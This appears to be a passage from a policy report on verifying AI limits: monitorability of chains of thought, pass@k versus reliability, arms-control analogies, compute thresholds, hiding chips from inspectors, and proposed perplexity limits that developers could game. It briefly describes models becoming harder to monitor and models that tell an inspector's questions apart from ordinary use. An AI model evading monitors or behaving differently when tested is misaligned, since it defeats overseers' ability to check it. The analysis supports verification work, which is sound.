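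OpenAI had been more optimistic in earlier work, which found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and that more post-training made them worse at it. The November study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up, although it calls both of its measures imperfect.

A rule that developers must read their models' reasoning could therefore lose much of its value even if nobody tried to get around it. A better rule would require developers to show, for each new model, how often their monitor catches planted misbehavior by that model. A falling detection rate would then show that a clean monitoring record had become weaker evidence of good behavior.

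### Best performance and reliable performance

A verifier also has to decide whether to measure what a model can do at its best or what it does every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how much the two can differ. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar ones.

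The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When allowed several attempts at a family of similar questions, they always got at least one right. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and similar versions of a question, they averaged 85.8 percent. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the failure rates may not match everyday use.

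Simple probability explains much of this. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, then over k attempts:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ

A limit on dangerous abilities should use the first formula. Suppose a model produces working instructions for a weapon in 10 percent of attempts. A consistency test that required four successes in a row would make the model look harmless, because it would pass only once in 10,000 runs of the test. But someone who tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of getting working instructions at least once.

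A claim of reliability needs the second formula. A model that reads a prescription correctly 97 percent of the time will almost certainly get at least one of four readings right, but about 11 percent of the time it will get at least one wrong. Claims about safeguards also need the second formula, because a filter has to work on every attempt.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes a strict measure of a model's reliability, the hardest benchmark on which it makes no mistakes. The researchers corrected faulty questions in existing benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible. However, even a perfect score on 150 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 percent, by the rule of three.

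The two kinds of claim also give developers opposite reasons to game a test, and a single average score is a poor target for either. A developer trying to stay under a danger limit benefits if the model does badly, so testers have to work hard to bring out its best performance. If the developer is claiming reliability instead, unusually good results help it, so testers need to repeat the test many times under ordinary conditions.

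### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20 percent of their questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. A secret test also becomes less reliable the more often a developer can take it. A developer could submit 20 equally safe versions of a model and release the one with the best score. If chance shifts each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), that best score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. A verifier should limit the number of attempts and record all of them.

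Random inspections catch evasion by companies better than evasion by models. If a developer switches off a safeguard for 30 days a year, four inspections on random days have only a 29 percent chance of catching it, and twelve have a 64 percent chance. Tamper-proof automatic records would be cheaper than frequent visits, but neither helps if the model can distinguish an inspector's questions from ordinary use.

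Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures could make a target harder to game. The benefit depends on whether the measures have different weaknesses. In the earlier group of 100 developers, 60 achieve the goal. If a test passes 90 percent of those 60 and 50 percent of the rest, a pass raises confidence that a developer achieves the goal from 60 percent to 73 percent. Passing three such tests raises it to 90 percent if their errors are independent.

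But if bad developers can pass all three tests with the same shortcut, the second and third tests catch no more of them and fail some good developers. Confidence after a pass then drops to 69 percent, lower than with one test. A verifier should therefore add tests that work in different ways, such as an attack on the model, an inspection of logs and a survey of users. Averaging the results would be a mistake for serious dangers, because a developer could offset a terrible score on one test with excellent scores on the others.

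Checks on real use come closest to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. A verifier could sample conversations and tasks, judge how the model behaved, and compare the results with its test scores. This is the best remedy for common failures, but it seriously intrudes on privacy, and the verifier needs secure access to records that most developers keep to themselves. It also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, although it can show whether the pre-release tests were realistic.

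Finally, a scheme can replace its targets on a schedule. METR measures how capable models are by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 the tasks had become too easy to give a precise answer. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had restricted models that could do 24-hour tasks, this estimate would have been too imprecise to show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was over the limit.

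In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The new tasks give a fuller picture of AI research ability but make new scores harder to compare with old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, warn in its title that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

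A scheme can reduce that problem by running the old and new tests side by side for one cycle, so everyone can see how the scores relate. It can also publish secret tests when it retires them. Outsiders could then look for broken questions and check whether the models that passed went on to behave well in use.

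## What could an international agreement on AI verify?

Replacing an outdated target is harder when rival governments have to agree on the new one, so an international agreement on AI would need a target that stays useful for years. Governments would also need to be able to check it in a country that may be trying to cheat. Negotiators of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties faced the same problem and solved it in several ways.

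### How arms control chose its targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Inspectors measure material because they can't measure a government's intention to build a bomb. Their basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium).

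The IAEA also estimates that a country would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The time available for detection should roughly match these estimates, according to guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, so inspectors have to check plutonium metal most often.

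Tracking nuclear material helps verify limits on nuclear weapons because a country physically can't build a weapon without enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The amount it needs changes little over decades.

The United States and the Soviet Union started with a weaker target. Their SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, such as silos, which satellites could see. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that verifying the number of warheads required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. But the heaviest Soviet missiles eventually carried ten warheads each, so a country could add thousands of warheads without adding a launcher. Both countries put more warheads on their missiles after the first agreement in 1972.

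By the late 1980s the Soviets had accepted inspections, and negotiators could count warheads on missiles. They still needed a shortcut for bombers, because crews can easily change a bomber's load. They agreed to count each bomber as carrying a fixed number of cruise missiles, set by its type, whatever it was carrying.

#### How much cheating matters?

In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister quotes a standard for "effective verification" set by US negotiator Paul Nitze. Under that standard, the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant treaty violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations.

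Nitze was defending the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Senator Jesse Helms said the Soviets might have up to 300 more of these missiles than the 650 they had declared, as Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported. Nitze conceded that no inspection system could rule out hidden missiles. But in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he argued that the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles or train troops to use them without the United States noticing, so the missiles would have little military value. (The foreword to a study of verification by Allan Krass warns that such disputes often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.)

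This argument doesn't work as well for AI. The owner of a hidden AI model could test it indoors and copy it at almost no cost, and it wouldn't deteriorate in storage. Nitze's standard also requires governments to know how large a violation must be to matter. They had a reasonable idea of this for missiles, but they don't for AI.

#### Errors in a proxy

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. The rock at the main Soviet test site transmitted those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of a "likely" violation. The United States withdrew the charge in 1990, after scientists took measurements at the Soviet site and corrected for the geology. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical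 work on nuclear testing in 1987, thinks politics influenced the accusation.

AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they estimated training compute from a data center's electricity use alone. They would also need to know how efficient its chips were, because better chips perform more operations with the same power.

#### A test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead bans toxic chemicals unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is much closer to the treaty's goal than a list of banned substances would be, because chlorine, which armies have used to kill people, also purifies drinking water.

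A chemical's purpose is harder to check than its weight, so governments also have to declare their production of certain listed chemicals, and inspectors visit the plants. The AI equivalent would be a ban on developing models for dangerous purposes. This would be even harder to verify, because one training run can produce a model that helps with both medical research and hacking.

### Four claims that add up to compliance

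Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA to work out what inspectors of an AI agreement would have to establish. They looked for a set of claims that, if all true, would logically guarantee that a country had not used large-scale computing to break the rules. By large-scale they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They arrived at four claims:

- The country's declarations about how it used its chips are accurate.
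- The uses it declared follow the rules.
- It made no other large-scale use of its declared data centers.
- It has no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, big enough to break the rules.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors would detect a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data center only 40 percent of the time, the government will build the hidden data center, and the 95 percent rate will hardly matter. It could also split a violation, doing half the prohibited training in a declared data center and half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check to prevent this.

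They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Owners or suppliers may tamper with them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
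| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Staff may be few or loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

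The last three could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the first three until researchers have done much more work on them.

Whistleblower programs work better against large projects. If each person on a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent for a project of 200 people and 18 percent for a project of 20.

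### Why an agreement would probably limit compute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could pursue three policy goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart would ideally choose a different goal, restricting dangerous AI development, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. But they call this "a difficult goal to discuss" while AI safety is poorly understood, so they use pretraining compute as a proxy.

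The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, makes the same compromise in its draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says it would be preferable to limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the paper calls compute "an available proxy".

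| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

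These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so someone with fewer chips could break the training limit only very slowly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. Their limits run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

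Even so, compute has advantages as a target. Besides being known in advance, it depends on physical chips, which inspectors can count. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments can therefore track new chips from the factory, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material.

Other governments would have much less time to respond than the IAEA allows for. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day. A country that expelled inspectors could finish a banned training run before other governments had agreed what to do. Visits every few months would be far too infrequent, so an agreement would need continuous monitoring and a quick way to cut the power.

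### A limit that weakens every year

The amount of plutonium in a bomb is nearly constant, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms. Suppose an ability takes T operations today and algorithms become g times more efficient each year. After t years, the same ability takes:

T / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To block the same models two years later, a government with a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to lower it to 10^25 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If it left the limit unchanged, a developer could then legally train a model as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

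The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a big difference to a treaty:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent of 10^25 after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
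| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

The study measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it misses most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, and the true rate for dangerous abilities could be higher. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, according to Scher and colleagues.

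Regular reviews would help keep the threshold effective as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for governments to meet at least once a year to review it. If algorithms become three times more efficient between meetings, each threshold should start at a third of the level the governments consider dangerous, so that it still works just before the next meeting. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

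MIRI also wants to slow the drift by banning research that makes AI more capable. If a ban cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the limit of 10^25 would need to fall only to 4.4 × 10^24 over two years. But research is much harder to inspect than a data center. Inspectors would have to rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find out what thousands of researchers were working on. They would also have to judge the purpose of an experiment, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

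Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can hold back any fixed level of ability indefinitely. They think verification could instead help governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. A compute limit has a better chance of achieving this more modest goal. A limit on pretraining loss would adjust automatically for some algorithmic progress, but it has problems of its own.

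### What a count of training compute leaves out

Even an up-to-date limit on training compute can miss part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning is the easiest part to include, and both MIRI's draft and California's SB 53 count it. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pretraining. DeepSeek made its R1 model mainly by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which raised its score on a difficult mathematics contest from 39 to 80 percent. Total training compute rose from about 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by Scher and colleagues' rounded figures. A single limit on the total would barely distinguish R1 from V3, which is a good reason for MIRI's separate, lower limit on further training.

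Computing done when a model is used is harder to include in an agreement than training compute. A finished model often does better if it can reason for longer or make many attempts, and its training total doesn't count that work. Governments could limit this computing too, but the amount is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a model needs 200 billion operations to produce each token. Writing 1,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million ordinary users takes 2 × 10^22 operations a day. A group that used the model to write a billion tokens about weapons would need only 2 × 10^20, or 1 percent of one day's total. Inspectors would have to know what the model was doing, which is far more intrusive than measuring total compute, or at least know how developers divide their compute among uses.

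The largest gap may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and gains much of its ability without repeating its training. DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and reported that the resulting model scored 73 percent on the same mathematics contest. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek used them all twice, the training would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to require reporting under MIRI's draft.

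The EU's AI Act partly addresses copying by counting the computing used to generate artificial training data as part of a model's training compute. But generating that data takes far less computing than training the model that wrote it. Counting the stronger model's training as well would close the gap, but it would probably cover nearly everyone, because so much of the text on the internet comes from AI models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was narrower. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's small copy would almost certainly have cost less.

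### Lower limits are harder to enforce

As algorithms improve, a government has to lower its compute limit to keep it effective. But a lower limit makes violations harder to detect, because breaking it takes fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data center can be and still be detected by inspectors. A data center with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is recognizable in satellite images. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

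A thousand H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months, so a data center that satellites would probably miss could already break that limit. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years about 110 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and inspectors would have to find a facility roughly the size of a shipping container.

The satellite evidence comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide its chips might conceal a much larger facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

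Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking chips from the factory, which doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would need to find only those sold before the agreement. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. Governments should therefore start tracking chips well before they agree on a limit, because inspectors may later have to find every chip sold untracked in the meantime.

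### Compute as a first filter

Current laws use compute more cautiously than MIRI's draft does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but may still release the model and can try to show that the presumption is wrong. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

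Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available first filter for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and outsiders can verify it early. They also warn against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks.

Wrongly flagging a harmless model does less harm when a compute threshold is only a filter that selects models for testing than when it bans them. Suppose 40 models exceed the threshold and 4 of them are dangerous. A ban would block the 36 harmless models, whereas a filter would put them through unnecessary tests. Governments can therefore set the threshold lower for a filter than for a ban, which leaves more room for algorithmic improvements that reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model. But a dangerous model below the threshold would not be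 tested, so a filter also needs regular updates and other triggers, such as high scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

An international agreement could select models by compute, then use evaluations to decide which of them a country may deploy. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, and secure hardware would have to keep each side from stealing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this technology soon, but doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a powerful government. They also warn that better security won't help if the evaluations don't measure what matters.

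Governments can build the inspection system before better evaluations exist. Baker and colleagues point out that most of the work is the same under any rule, because inspectors always have to establish which models, data and code a country used. An agreement could begin with a compute limit. If researchers later developed a reliable test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, the parties could require that test and use the same inspectors, sensors and secure computers to check the results.

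## Should limits on AI be set by how well a model predicts text?

A compute limit weakens every year because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text, a measure that doesn't have this weakness. He hoped this would help with pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable.

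Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures and raised three objections. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A compute limit at California's threshold would have missed those models, while a limit on how well a model predicts text would apply regardless of the compute used to train it.

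### How to score a prediction

Before each token of a text, a pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, it is 4.6. Pretraining loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the average over all T tokens of a test text:

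L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The same sum shows how far the model could compress the text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss on a token, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is the minimum number of bits needed to store that token for someone who has the same model. A passage of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 nats would take about 1,300 bits, or 160 bytes. To compress text that well, a model has to learn a lot about grammar, facts and how programs work. Pachocki thinks most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

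Some experimental evidence supports this. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, which suggests that a limit on loss could hold back particular abilities. But Du and colleagues kept the training text, tokenization and model design fixed, and rival companies differ in all three.

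*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that lower loss doesn't always mean more right answers. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90 percent of the time and always 60 percent confident, so its loss is 0.55. The other is right only 85 percent of the time but always 95 percent confident, so its loss is 0.49 and a limit on loss would stop it first, even though it is less accurate.

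### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limit

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 onward, OpenAI measures it on some of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main losses. The other two columns below are calculated from those losses, assuming natural logarithms.

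| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The first to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. He based the limits on perplexity and unspecified "other measurements". He told MIT Technology Review that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easy to game (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race*, 2026).

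He couldn't say which capabilities would appear as the loss fell from 0.70 to 0.68, and he warned that nobody may be testing for them yet. Experience with earlier losses doesn't help much in predicting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the proposal and connected it to a White House accord in which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. On November 30 he and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, published their own essay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on a series of limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its best models in September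 "at a real competitive cost". Neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, as The Rupture Brief points out, so each company would measure itself.

### The sudden fall in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had listed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

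At the newer rate, a developer whose best model had a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, reaching those levels would take between two and a half and four years. If the newer rate holds, developers have very little time to agree on a limit and build better monitoring.

It may not hold. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years before the fall. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem early in 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, using computing power it already had. Progress could then slow once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but the explanation doesn't require any new speedup from AI doing the research, so it is a sensible one to rule out first.

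The measurements may also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code, the kind of text OpenAI uses for its test. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, nearly a year of progress at the older rate. With a million tokens, the error would be 0.002. (Testing every model on the same text, as OpenAI did, cancels some of this noise when comparing them.)

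METR was also puzzled that two broad indices of model capability show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) explains that, in a note of December 5, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss scores a model on one token at a time, but most benchmark tasks let it write many tokens before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports. If it is right, a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in what models can do.

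### The same predictor with two different scores

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. David Manheim, who helped classify the forms of Goodhart's law, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he warns that a simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

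Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900 nats. One splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 900 nats | 900 nats |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Length of the passage | 4,000 bytes | 4,000 bytes |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Model A's loss per token looks like GPT-4's, while model B's is already in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference, because the passage has the same number of bytes however a model splits it into tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* also removes it, by multiplying each model's loss per token by its number of tokens to get the total loss, then dividing every total by the same token count.

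Three defenders of the proposal, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that this was easy to correct and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal yet. They were right on both points. But Manheim's complaint was partly that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss per token would look worse than it should, hiding some real progress. That wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

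Measuring loss per byte doesn't make results comparable when companies use different test texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than original code. For this reason, Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

Even comparing the slopes of the loss curves could mislead. Suppose each company builds a model that halves its avoidable errors, the ones a perfect predictor wouldn't make. If those errors add 0.40 to the loss on one company's code and 0.20 on the other's, the first curve falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.10. The first company would seem to be improving twice as fast, although both have made the same progress.

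Setting one limit for all companies therefore requires testing their models on the same text. An outside verifier could collect text written after the models finished training, keep it secret, run every company's models on it and publish only the loss per byte. Pachocki's proposal is compatible with this. Mowshowitz thinks that until such a test exists, the scores are useful for comparing models from the same company. He is probably right, but a company could use those scores only to set a limit for itself.

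### What a model learns after pretraining

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
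| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, as measured by their loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

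Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This is a serious problem for a limit, because a relying party wants to know whether the finished model is below a particular level of ability. A company that stays above a loss of 0.70 has shown only that its model predicts text no better than that.

According to *Epoch AI*, a summary of the research group's work, Anthropic adapted its index from the group's public one but uses mostly internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores or compare them with Epoch's. This weakens the index as evidence, but OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training.

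*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokenizers, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

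Dividing one by the other gives 52 percent, so a limit on loss might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't think this makes the limit a bad idea, since half speed may be enough to be useful. But the models he studied came from companies that were free to improve both stages of training. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss could be faster than he measured. It is also unclear whether the result applies to the most capable models, whose developers don't publish their weights.

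Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, and his main result barely changed. This makes Ord's concern about code seem less serious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's small test set is sound.

### A limit that rewards looking worse

The second objection is that a developer can deliberately raise its model's loss to make the model look worse at predicting text than it is. Kaplan thinks this would be very easy.

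A developer can make a model score worse at predicting text without making it less capable. Suppose the developer changes the model so that it always gives 10 percent of its probability to a meaningless token that never appears in text. Every correct token then gets 0.9 times its previous probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A loss of 0.70 would rise to 0.81. When the developer wanted to use the model, a short program could delete the meaningless token and restore the original predictions exactly. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

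A verifier with access to the model could catch tricks this crude by making small adjustments to the model and recording the lowest loss it can reach. A company that stopped pretraining at a loss of 0.71, recorded that figure, and then continued much the same training under another name would be harder to deal with. The rule would have to cover the lowest loss at any stage of training, and the verifier would need the training records.

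Manheim grants that deliberately sabotaging a model's predictions on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives. That seems right while companies publish their losses only for research, but less so once their loss determines whether they may finish a model worth billions of dollars.

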